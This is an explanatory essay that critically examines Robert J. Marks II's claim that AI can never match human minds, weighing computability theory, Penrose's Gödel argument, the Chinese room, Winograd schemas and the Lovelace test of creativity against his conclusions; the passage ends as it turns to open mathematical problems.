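# Robert J. Marks II's argument that AI can never match human minds

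## Who is Robert J. Marks, and what does he mean by "non-computable"?

Robert J. Marks II (born 1950) is an American electrical engineer who argues that artificial intelligence will never match the human mind. He is a Distinguished Professor at Baylor University in Waco, Texas, and directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains features of living things better than unguided evolution does. His argument depends on the computer science term "non-computable", which mathematicians use for tasks that no step-by-step procedure can perform. Marks also applies it to human traits such as love, pain and creativity, and much of the disagreement about his conclusion is over whether the term fits those traits.

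Marks knows the technology firsthand. He taught at the University of Washington from 1977 to 2003, and in 1991 he and his colleagues used neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) to forecast demand for electric power. Six years later, 32 major North American utilities were using neural networks. He was the first president of the Neural Networks Council of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and edited its journal on neural networks from 1992 to 1997. With Russell Reed he wrote *Neural Smithing* (1999), a textbook on training such networks. He now writes columns for the news outlet Newsmax and for Mind Matters, the Bradley Center's news site, and in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020) he urged the United States to keep developing AI weapons.

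He has also worked on intelligent design, often with William Dembski, one of its leading proponents. In 2007 Baylor's administration shut down a website where Marks attributed their joint work to an "Evolutionary Informatics Lab" at the university. Marks contested the decision, and the site reappeared on a server outside Baylor.

In January 2026, Marks summarized his thesis about AI in a letter offering lectures to the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Marks (2026) called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "incredible" and wrote that the technology will disrupt and change everything people do. But he also wrote that AI, "both now and in the future, will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". He compared this limit to the impossibility of trisecting an arbitrary angle with only a compass and straightedge, or of building a perpetual-motion machine.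 He also denied that machines will eventually replace attorneys, physicians, programmers, novelists and world leaders.

That is two claims, one about what a machine can feel and one about what it can do. No test of performance can settle the first, but events can prove him wrong about the second.

In May 2026, Marks wrote about an OpenAI model that had just beaten a bound in the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the mathematician Paul Erdős had believed the bound was the best possible. In his Mind Matters column, *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math* (2026), Marks called the work "jaw-dropping" but classed it as a clever combination of known ideas. He wrote that he would concede real invention once AI had "the equivalent of a true flash of genius", and that he had so far seen no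 evidence of one. This is a softer position than January's "never", because it leaves open the possibility of machine creativity, which a theorem against it would rule out.

Mind Matters prints an appeal below Marks's columns for donations to the Bradley Center, which he directs. It describes the center's work as done "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that human beings differ in kind from everything else. Marks offers the limits of AI as evidence for that belief, so the center takes for granted what he is trying to support. That is a reason to check the steps of his argument closely, though it does not make any of them wrong.

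### Algorithms and the computers of the future

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that someone or something can carry out without judgment. In *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from his book *Non-Computable You*, Marks (2022) gives the examples of a recipe for German chocolate cake and the directions to his house. An algorithm may include chance, as in Monopoly, where the rules are fixed even though each game depends on dice rolls. Every computer program is an algorithm, so Marks uses "non-algorithmic" and "non-computable" interchangeably, and AI cannot do anything these terms describe.

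Neural networks are no exception. Training sets a language model's weights, which no programmer writes down, but training is itself an algorithm, and so is the series of multiplications and additions by which the finished model picks its next word. In the same passage, Marks makes the stronger claim that computers do only what humans program them to do. This does not follow, because a trained network can carry out a procedure that no person wrote or could describe in detail. His argument about computability needs only the weaker claim that computers run nothing but algorithms.

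Proving anything about all algorithms requires a precise model of a computer, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 1, a rule might make it write a 0, move one square to the right and go to state B. The machine keeps following its rules until none applies, and then it stops. Given enough time, it can do anything a modern computer can do.

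The American logician Alonzo Church had meanwhile invented a notation for computing, the lambda calculus, which turned out to compute exactly the same things as Turing machines. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but the standard attempts to make that idea precise have all led to the same set of computable tasks.

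Marks needs the thesis to answer the objection that future computers may do what today's cannot. In *Cannot Compute*, a spring 2023 article in Salvo, he replies that a Turing machine might take a billion times longer than a modern computer, but its abilities are equivalent. Better hardware adds speed and memory, but it does not expand the set of tasks that algorithms can perform. A quantum computer has the same limit, since an ordinary computer can simulate one, if very slowly. Marks is right on this point, and anything proved impossible for a Turing machine is impossible for every computer that runs algorithms, including future ones.

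### What no algorithm can do

The best-known non-computable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. This is often easy, as with a program that counts down from ten and then ends, or one that repeats a line forever. It is harder with a program that works through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, so anyone who could tell whether this program stops would also know whether the conjecture is true.

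Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The proof starts by supposing the opposite.

1. Suppose a programmer has written `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of a program `p` and an input `x`, and it always finishes. It returns True if `p` would eventually stop when run on `x`, and False if `p` would run forever.

2. The programmer can then use it inside another short program:

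```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass        # loop forever
    else:
        return          # stop at once
```

3. The text of a program is data like any other, so `contrary` can take its own text as input. Run `contrary(contrary)`.

4. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns True, then `contrary` goes into the endless loop. It never stops, so True was the wrong answer.

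5. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns False, then `contrary` stops at once, so False was the wrong answer.

`halts` can return no other answer, so it fails on this input however it is written. The program assumed in the first step therefore cannot exist.

A concrete example shows how the trick works. Suppose `halts` runs the program it is checking for a million steps and returns False if the program has not stopped by then. When `contrary(contrary)` runs, the checker starts simulating `contrary`, which begins by calling the checker, which starts another simulation of a million steps. That inner simulation cannot finish within the million steps allowed, so the checker returns False, meaning that `contrary` will run forever. But `contrary` then stops, so the checker's answer is wrong. A limit of a billion steps would fail in the same way.

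Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns behavior rather than code and some programs have it while others don't. Salvo's example is whether a program will ever print the number 3. The answer is obvious if the first line is "PRINT 3", but no method works for all programs. Given any program `p` and input `x`, one can write a new program that runs `p` on `x` with all of its printing switched off and then prints 3. The new program prints 3 exactly when `p` stops on `x`. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints 3 could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

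Marks's remaining example concerns compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A file of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute this number for every file. If some program `K` could, we could write a second program that goes through all possible files, shortest first, and uses `K` to find and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a file must exist, because there are infinitely many files but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the second program, with the code of `K` included, might be only 50,000 bits long. It would then print a file that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. (If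 `K` is very long, a higher threshold restores the contradiction, since writing a larger number takes only a few more digits.) Compression software often finds short versions of files, but no algorithm can always tell whether a still shorter version exists.

Nobody disputes this mathematics. It has been standard material in computer science courses for decades.

### The argument, and the step that the theorems leave open

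With these results in hand, Marks's reasoning fits in three lines:

1. Computers only execute algorithms.
2. Some human capacities are not algorithmic.
3. Therefore computers will never have those capacities.

If both premises are true, and "algorithmic" means the same thing in each, the conclusion follows. Premise 1 is close to a definition, and Marks can use the Church–Turing thesis to apply it to future machines, so critics have little to gain by attacking it.

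The theorems give premise 2 very little support, so each of Marks's arguments for it has to be judged on its own merits. In Mind Matters' *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook*, a longer excerpt from his first chapter, the capacities he has in mind include love, compassion, empathy, sadness, happiness, understanding, creativity, sentience and consciousness. He allows that machines may imitate some of these, but notes that a few lines of code can make a computer print "I love you" beside a smiley face while it feels nothing. To argue that machines can't have the real capacities, he appeals to qualia (the felt qualities of experience), to John Searle's Chinese room for understanding, and to Selmer Bringsjord's Lovelace test for creativity.

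Before the 1930s, people could reasonably hope to find a procedure for solving every well-defined problem. Turing ended that hope, so Marks can fairly say that some things are beyond every possible computer. But it does not follow that people can do them. No one has a method that tells, for every program, whether it will stop, and programmers get stuck on hard cases just as their tools do. Marks's comparisons from January 2026 have the same gap, since people cannot build perpetual-motion machines or trisect an arbitrary angle with only a compass and straightedge either. To show from the theorems that humans can do more than computers, Marks would need to name a provably non-computable task that people reliably perform, and he does not.

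He could not find one by pointing to human achievements either, however brilliant. The halting problem is non-computable because it covers infinitely many programs. For any finite list of questions, a trivial algorithm can give all the right answers by looking them up in a table. Everything a person says, writes and invents in a lifetime is finite, so some program would produce the same output. Nobody could write that program in advance, and it might understand nothing, as Marks would say. But its existence means that a record of what people have done can never show that they did it non-algorithmically, in Turing's sense.

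Marks's claim that feelings are non-computable raises a different difficulty. Each case of the halting problem has a right answer, and "non-computable" means that no algorithm gets all the answers right. The taste of a lemon is an experience, so it has no right answer for an algorithm to get. Marks argues that it is non-computable because nobody can convey the experience of biting a lemon to a man born without taste or smell, and so nobody can write an algorithm for it. That claim about consciousness may be true, but Turing's proof has no bearing on it, even though Marks uses the same word for both.

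People who believe that the mind is a computer also have a premise to defend. The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that one can follow step by step, and neither Church nor Turing proved that everything that happens in a brain amounts to such a procedure. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that not everything does, and he tried to show this mathematically. Marks names Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* as a great influence.

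## Does he show that experience and understanding are beyond computers?

Marks bases his case for non-computable experience on everyday sensations. Besides the lemon, he gives the example of his own broken wrist. An emergency physician pulled on his hand and arm until the bones crunched back into line. Marks had heard that bone-setting hurts, but hearing about the pain was nothing like feeling it. In Salvo, he gives the example of an orange. A man who has never tasted or smelled anything can learn the chemistry of the juice, the physics of chewing and the biology of taste buds and still not know what an orange tastes like.

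Marks draws the same conclusion as he does from the lemon: what nobody can explain to this man, nobody can program into a computer.

### Describing an experience and building something that has it

Marks's argument is weakest where he infers that what can't be explained can't be programmed. He knows that describing a pain differs from duplicating it, and he says he means duplication, but all his evidence is about description. A surgeon who repaired the man's nerves would enable him to taste oranges without describing anything. Parents don't need a theory of taste to produce children who can taste oranges.

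The same test would rule out experience in human brains. Suppose scientists described the brain of someone eating an orange, down to the last molecule. Reading the description would not give the man the taste, yet the person whose brain it describes is tasting the orange. So if a description of something fails to convey an experience, we can't infer from that whether the thing has one.

A better argument for Marks is that nobody has shown why running a program should produce any feeling. Salvo mentions artificial noses and tongues, which detect the molecules in an orange but take no pleasure in them. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the question of why a system feels anything the hard problem of consciousness, because even a full explanation of how the system sorts information and controls its behavior seems to leave that question open.

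Behavior doesn't settle the matter either. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, describes a computer with a pressure sensor and a friendly manner. If the user hits it, it becomes curt, and at the next login it complains that the blow hurt. Rapaport notes that engineers could build this with existing technology, and he leaves readers to decide whether the sensor's signal is a pain. Marks would say no, and most people would probably agree with him about a machine this simple. But they can't base that judgment on the machine's words, because a person in pain might say the same thing.

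But brains present the same puzzle. Nobody has explained why signals passing between neurons cause pain, yet they do. So the lack of an explanation for how computers could feel doesn't show that they can't.

Researchers had not resolved this by 2026. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) still lists qualia as a possible exception to his view that cognition is computable, and refers readers to several discussions from 2025. Among the people he cites, the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, which would make conscious software unlikely. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects that AI systems will soon count as conscious on some mainstream theories and not on others, and that nobody will know which theories are right. Marks's conclusion about feeling is therefore respectable, but his certainty is harder to defend, since the lemon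 argument fails and the hard problem leaves the question open.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

In his January 2026 letter, Marks wrote that his arguments echo those of Roger Penrose. Penrose's main argument is more ambitious than the one about lemons, because he claims that people can recognize certain mathematical truths that no computer can.

The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, and a program can apply the rules and print the theorems one after another. For any formal system S that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about numbers that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, then G would be false. So if S proves only truths, it can't prove G, which means that G is true. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but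 Wrigley points out in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose someone claims that a mathematician's mind is a particular program. That program corresponds to some system S, so it can never prove S's Gödel sentence. But the mathematician can follow the reasoning above and see that the sentence is true. So the mathematician can do something the program can't, and the same argument applies to any other program.

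The mathematician has shown only that *if* S is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), then G is true. Programs can prove this too. To outdo the program, the mathematician must also know that S is consistent. If S is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, that means knowing that this reasoning never leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People don't have a good record of recognizing consistency by insight either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed that his system for arithmetic was sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 pointing out a contradiction in it.

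The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Lucas's answer. People do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. This describes mathematicians fairly well, but it doesn't separate them from computers, because a program can also make guesses, find errors and revise its conclusions. Such a program is still an algorithm, but its output is not a list of certain truths, so Gödel's theorem doesn't identify a truth that the program must miss, as Lucas's argument requires.

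The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also objected in 1967 that constructing a program's Gödel sentence requires knowing the program in detail. If the mind runs an algorithm, that algorithm may be so complicated that nobody could ever write it down, let alone find its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, but his reply assumes that the task is possible with their help.

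Penrose's wording allows for something like this. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports his conclusion that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound method to find out what is true. They could still be using an algorithm that works but that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose thought that neither natural selection nor engineering was likely to have produced such an algorithm. He may be right, but this claim rests on a judgment about what is plausible rather than on Gödel's theorem.

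He also offered a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives the steps. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it. This contradicts the supposition that F captures all my reasoning. But the second step assumes that I know I am sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer, so the assumption must be rejected.

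There is also some evidence about how people do on non-computable problems. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a two-symbol Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape. The answers are known as Busy Beaver numbers. For one, two, three and four states, the longest runs are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. No algorithm can compute the whole sequence, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. One could run any machine for the maximum number of steps, and if it was still going, it would never stop.

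If mathematicians had a general power to see which machines stop, they could work through these cases by insight. Instead, the five-state case took decades. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but there are about 17 trillion possible five-state machines, and nobody proved until 2024 that none of the others runs longer before stopping. An online collaboration did it by writing programs that ruled out large groups of machines, proving the hardest cases separately, and checking the result with a proof-checking program. By then its members had already found a six-state machine that would stop or run forever depending on the answer to a number puzzle that nobody knew how to solve. This history doesn't refute Penrose, who never claimed that people can solve every case, but it looks much more like hard work with partial methods than like a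 faculty that computers lack.

Rapaport notes that everyone who studies Turing's proof accepts that the halting problem is non-computable, but no argument that some part of cognition is non-computable has won that kind of agreement, and most logicians reject the argument from Gödel. He adds that cognition is an informal idea, so someone would first have to define an aspect of it precisely enough for a mathematical proof to apply. He concludes that there is no scientific reason to doubt that AI can succeed. That goes a little far, because people can have reasons for a belief without having a proof. But his point is strong against Marks, who presents non-computable human abilities as an established result of computer science when no such result exists.

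### Is the mind more than the brain?

Even if Penrose were right, Marks would be an odd ally for him, because Penrose thinks the brain produces consciousness by physical means, through physics that a computer can't simulate. He expects that explaining consciousness may take a revolution in physics. With the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the relevant quantum processes take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt this proposal.

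Marks thinks that part of the mind lies outside the brain. In a radio interview (Mind Matters, *Why Computers Will Never Understand What They are Doing*), he said that he is a Christian and believes that there is "something there beyond the brain". He defended the idea in *Minding the Brain* (2023), a collection he edited with Angus Menuge and Brian Krouse. In his 2026 letter, he offers a lecture on it that cites neuroscience and near-death experiences.

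Marks's example from neuroscience is Benjamin Libet, who asked volunteers in the 1980s to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it. A brain signal began to build about half a second before the movement, but the volunteers reported the urge to move only about a fifth of a second before it. Libet thought people could still cancel the movement in the remaining time, and Marks takes this "free won't" as a sign of something external to the brain. But the brain may well do the canceling. In a small 2013 study, Elisa Filevich, Simone Kühn and Patrick Haggard found that brain activity before a cue differed according to whether people then chose to respond quickly or to hold back. A veto also doesn't require anything non-computable, since programs routinely cancel scheduled actions.

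Near-death reports are harder to assess. They come from people who recovered, so it is difficult to establish whether an experience took place while the brain was inactive or while it was shutting down or recovering. Marks's story of the broken wrist suggests that experience depends on the brain. He envied his grandson, who slept through the setting of a broken leg under anesthesia. A drug that acts on the nervous system had removed the pain. A dualist (someone who believes that the mind is not physical) can reply that the mind needs a working brain to receive signals from the body, but then the example does not support dualism.

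In the interview, Marks said that a materialist, who believes that everything is physical, has "no other place to go" than to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything people can. Penrose is a counterexample, because he believes that the brain is physical and that computers can't match it. John Searle, whom Marks also relies on, believed that brains produce minds physically and that programs can't produce them.

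### The Chinese room

Searle's thought experiment, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), concerns understanding. He was responding to software by the Yale researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same answer.

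Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him a story and questions about it. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules would only be doing what he does, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

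In Marks's version of the story, the room contains file cabinets with billions of questions and their answers. Searle finds the sheet that exactly matches the question and copies out the answer. This makes it easy to agree that nobody in the room understands anything, but no such file could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^50, or 10^200, possible strings of 50 words. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but if one in every 10^100 made sense, there would still be 10^100 questions. Billions of sheets would cover almost none of them, so the room would fail as soon as someone asked an unusual question.

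Language models can answer questions that nobody has asked before, so they can't work like Marks's file cabinets and must compute answers from what they have learned. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts an argument that a giant table of answers might contain nothing that resembles thought, but a program small enough to exist would need ways to represent concepts and reason with them. Aaronson declined to say whether such a program would have a mind.

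Searle's own version avoids this arithmetic problem, because a finite book of rules can produce answers to endlessly many questions. But following the rules by hand would be slow. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word it writes, so a person doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years per word. This should make us less sure of what we would find if we could watch the whole process, though it doesn't refute Searle.

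The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything and do the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

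The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes why some critics think this answer misses the point. Suppose people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies won't be about Searle or reflect his memories or opinions. The philosopher David Cole argued that if running the program creates a mind, it is a different mind from Searle's, so we can learn nothing about it from Searle's failure to understand Chinese. Penrose, who sides with Searle here, finds it very implausible that a second understanding could exist without affecting the consciousness of the person carrying out the program.

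Neither side can check whether the system understands. The systems reply shows that Searle needs a further argument to get from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing does", but it doesn't show that the system understands. More importantly for Marks's argument, Searle assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's and then denies that it understands, so the Chinese room can't set any limit on how well a computer will perform.

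### The missile, the bridge and the tuna

Marks has to look at real machines for evidence about performance. Marks (2020), in *The Case for Killer Robots*, argued that AI lacks common sense. He cited Watson, the IBM computer that beat champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its developers had worried that puns and double meanings would trip it up. He also gave the sentence "the missile cannot destroy the bridge because it is too big". People see that "it" means the bridge, but AI can take it to mean the missile. *Non-Computable You* adds the newspaper headline "Tuna Biting Off Washington Coast", which means that the fishing is good, not that tuna are eating the beach. According to a passage quoted in The Federalist's review of the book, *Why Artificial Intelligence Can Never Outpace Humans*, AI "can't recognize ambiguity".

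These were reasonable examples of a real weakness. The missile sentence is what computer scientists call a Winograd schema, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. (If "it" is too *small*, "it" refers to the missile.) The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences in 2011 because he thought a program would need common sense to pass it. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58 percent right, while guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

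But by 2019 several language models had passed 90 percent, as Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). So the weakness was already disappearing when Marks's book came out in January 2020. Today's leading chatbots read the missile sentence correctly, and can explain both meanings of the tuna headline and why one of them is funny. They still make mistakes, some of them strange, but this kind of ambiguity no longer reliably distinguishes a computer from a person.

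The Federalist's reviewer partly anticipated this, writing that programs that handle ambiguity better are only getting better at mimicking understanding. That may be so, but if wrong answers show that a machine doesn't understand, right answers should be some evidence that it does. If right answers count for nothing, then the wrong answers were never the real evidence, and the claim rests only on Searle's thought experiment. Aaronson similarly complains that critics of AI say machines can't think even in principle, then support this by listing things machines can't yet do.

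Marks's remaining claim is that a computer may answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. Nobody has refuted that, and no benchmark could. But it doesn't support his prediction that machines will never replace attorneys or physicians. If a program reads contracts more accurately than a lawyer does, clients benefit whether or not it understands what it reads.

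## Is he right that AI cannot be creative?

Marks's claim about creativity is the part of his argument that comes closest to a testable prediction, because people can judge whether a machine's output is original but can't observe whether the machine feels pain. Marks traces his view to Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

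Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950. He doubted that people can be sure of doing anything really new, and he wrote that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he had calculated carelessly, which makes it a weak answer. He gave a better one later in the same paper, where he proposed building a machine that learns and expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

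In *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, an excerpt from *Non-Computable You*, Marks agrees that computers surprise people but denies that this makes them creative. A program might search a huge number of designs and return one nobody expected. Marks credits the programmer, who chose which designs the program would search.

### Who supplies the information?

Marks and William Dembski had tried to quantify a similar idea. Their 2009 paper *Conservation of Information in Search* compares a search with blind guessing. For example, a lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, so a burglar who guesses blindly has a 60-in-a-million chance of opening it in 60 tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the burglar can set one dial at a time and is certain to succeed within 60 tries. The clicks raise the chance of success by a factor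 of about 17,000, or roughly 2^14, which Dembski and Marks call 14 bits of "active information".

Dembski and Marks argue that this information must come from somewhere. They build on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Across all possible locks, for example, a click is no more likely at the right digit than at a wrong one, so listening is no better than guessing. A method that works must therefore suit the problem. Dembski and Marks argue that finding such a method takes, on average, at least as much information as the method saves. They credit the programmer with supplying this information in a computer search.

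The main criticism is that most of the "possible problems" in the average are random noise, with no pattern for any method to use. The mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection in 2007 to Dembski's earlier use of the theorems. Real problems usually have structure, and similar designs tend to perform similarly. The burglar can use the clicks without having built the lock or knowing its combination beforehand, because the information comes from the lock. Similarly, a programmer can choose a good general search method without contributing anything to the particular answer.

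Choosing the method takes work, and Marks is right that it deserves credit. But people also start with advantages they did not create, such as a brain, a language and an education. We credit Newton with his theory of gravity even though others taught him, so supplying the starting point does not earn someone all the credit for what follows.

### AlphaGo and the self-sacrificing dweebs

Marks wanted a definition of creativity that didn't depend on surprise, and he took it from Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci devised the Lovelace test, which Marks, in *Machines with Minds?* (2022), sets out in a note. An artificial agent passes if it meets three conditions:

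1. It produces some output.
2. The output is not a fluke hardware error, but comes from processes that the agent can repeat.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. In the second game, it made a move so unlike human play that some commentators first took it for a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Marks accepts that the programmers probably did not anticipate the move, but he writes that they had trained AlphaGo to play Go "and that's what it did". In Salvo, he compares AlphaGo to a Roomba sweeping the floor.

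His other example comes from his own research. The US Office of Naval Research hired him and Ben Thompson, of Penn State's Applied Research Lab, to find simple rules that would make a swarm perform a given task. One simulation had predators called bullies chasing prey called dweebs around a closed square room. The software tried thousands of rules to find those that would keep the last dweeb alive longest.

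The winning rules astonished Marks. A single dweeb attracted all the bullies and led them in circles while the other dweebs huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, the survivors scattered until another dweeb took over as the decoy. Nothing in the code called for sacrifice, but Marks says that the program "absolutely" did not pass, because he and Thompson had told it to find the best strategy and it did.

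The swarm does fail Bringsjord's test, because Marks could explain the result once he had seen it. While one dweeb kept every bully busy, the rest were safe, so the swarm lasted longer. But he gives no such explanation of AlphaGo's move. He says only that the programmers had trained AlphaGo to play Go, which is a different reason for saying it fails the test.

### Two tests under one name

Marks uses two criteria for creativity. The first, from Bringsjord, is that experts cannot explain the program's output. The second, his own, is that the program does something outside what people programmed or trained it to do. He combined them in Mind Matters' *Did the GPT3 Chatbot Pass the Lovelace Creativity Test?* (2022), which defines creativity as performance "beyond the intent or explanation" of the programmer.

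In his 2022 book, Marks gave examples of what would meet his own criterion. AlphaGo would pass if, without further programming, it beat all comers at the simple board game Parcheesi, engaged Lee in trash talk, or psychoanalyzed him to gain an edge. The swarm would pass if some dweebs began attacking lone bullies. Marks also pointed out that AlphaGo couldn't explain the rules of Go. Two years earlier, in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines? Has the Lovelace Test Been Passed?*, he had suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it played checkers without more programming. Bringsjord told him that this would only be problem-solving, since Go and checkers have the same formal structure.

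No program could meet this criterion if it is taken strictly. Marks writes that dweebs will never kill a bully because the code doesn't give them the ability. That is true, but no program does anything its code and data don't allow. If this is what he means by uncreative, he could have reached his verdict without examining AlphaGo or the swarm.

The criterion is more useful if we read it loosely, so that a system passes if it does things nobody specifically built it to do. General-purpose language models met that standard some time ago. They can explain Go, discuss an opponent's psychology and produce trash talk on request. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3, which was not built as a chess program, won a chess tournament between such models on Google's Kaggle platform. Marks was right about AlphaGo, which never learned to do any of this, but he was using it as evidence about all AI.

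His test of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, shows how he might respond. In December 2022 he asked it to multiply 1111 by 2, and it answered 22. When he asked it to solve 3x + 234 = 567, it gave 123 instead of 111. It also couldn't count the words in the question "Does this question contain ten words?" Marks argued that GPT-3 had seen plenty of arithmetic lessons in its training data and had learned nothing from them, so it "flunks" the Lovelace test. This suggests that a model that did learn from such lessons would pass. But he added that people could train AI to do these things, and that the creativity would then belong to the people. As with the ambiguous sentences, he counts a machine's failures against it but gives it no credit for success.

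### What would count as an explanation?

Bringsjord's criterion is harder to apply. No programmer chooses a language model's weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the model produced a particular sentence. Jack Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team working on this problem, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team was shifting toward safety work with nearer-term uses. If an output passes when the designers cannot explain how their system produced it, many outputs of current models seem to pass.

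Bringsjord foresaw this objection in 2020, when he told Marks that developers might remind him of his own criticism that their systems are "black boxes". He answered that people already understand the tasks. Go has a perfect strategy that a simple algorithm could find with enough time, and keeping a car in its lane is simpler still, so he thought it mattered little that nobody can follow how a network learned to do these tasks. He would be more impressed by a good novel, if no one had stored it or its passages in the machine beforehand.

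He also thought the test needed revising for deep learning. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines? The Lovelace Test Raises the Stakes*, he proposed an ideal observer who knows everything that went into the system. If even this observer couldn't say where the output came from, the machine would have done something astonishing. Bringsjord compared such a machine to the human brain, since no neuroscientist can explain how John Updike came up with a given page of *The Witches of Eastwick*.

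But an observer who knew everything about a language model could trace each multiplication from the prompt to the last word. If that counts as an explanation, no algorithm can ever pass the test. And if the brain is physical, an observer who knew everything about Updike's brain might explain his page in the same way. If an explanation must instead be one that a human expert can understand, models pass constantly. Even the choice of one dull synonym over another would count as creative when nobody can identify the reason for it.

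Georgios Mappouras, a computer engineer in Silicon Valley, raised a related problem when Marks interviewed him in the autumn of 2025. If engineers deliberately built a creative machine, they could explain its creative output by saying they had designed it that way. Marks replied that he had no idea how anyone would design such a machine. But he saw another difficulty, which was that to show an idea was new, someone would have to check that it wasn't already in the enormous amount of training text.

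### The problems nobody had solved

In the same conversation, Marks proposed avoiding the training-data difficulty by giving AI open problems in mathematics. Nobody has solved them, so their solutions can't be in the training data. The Discovery Institute podcast Intelligent Design the Future rebroadcast the conversation as *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026). Marks named the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and said that if AI solved any of these, it would be "indisputable proof that AI was creative".

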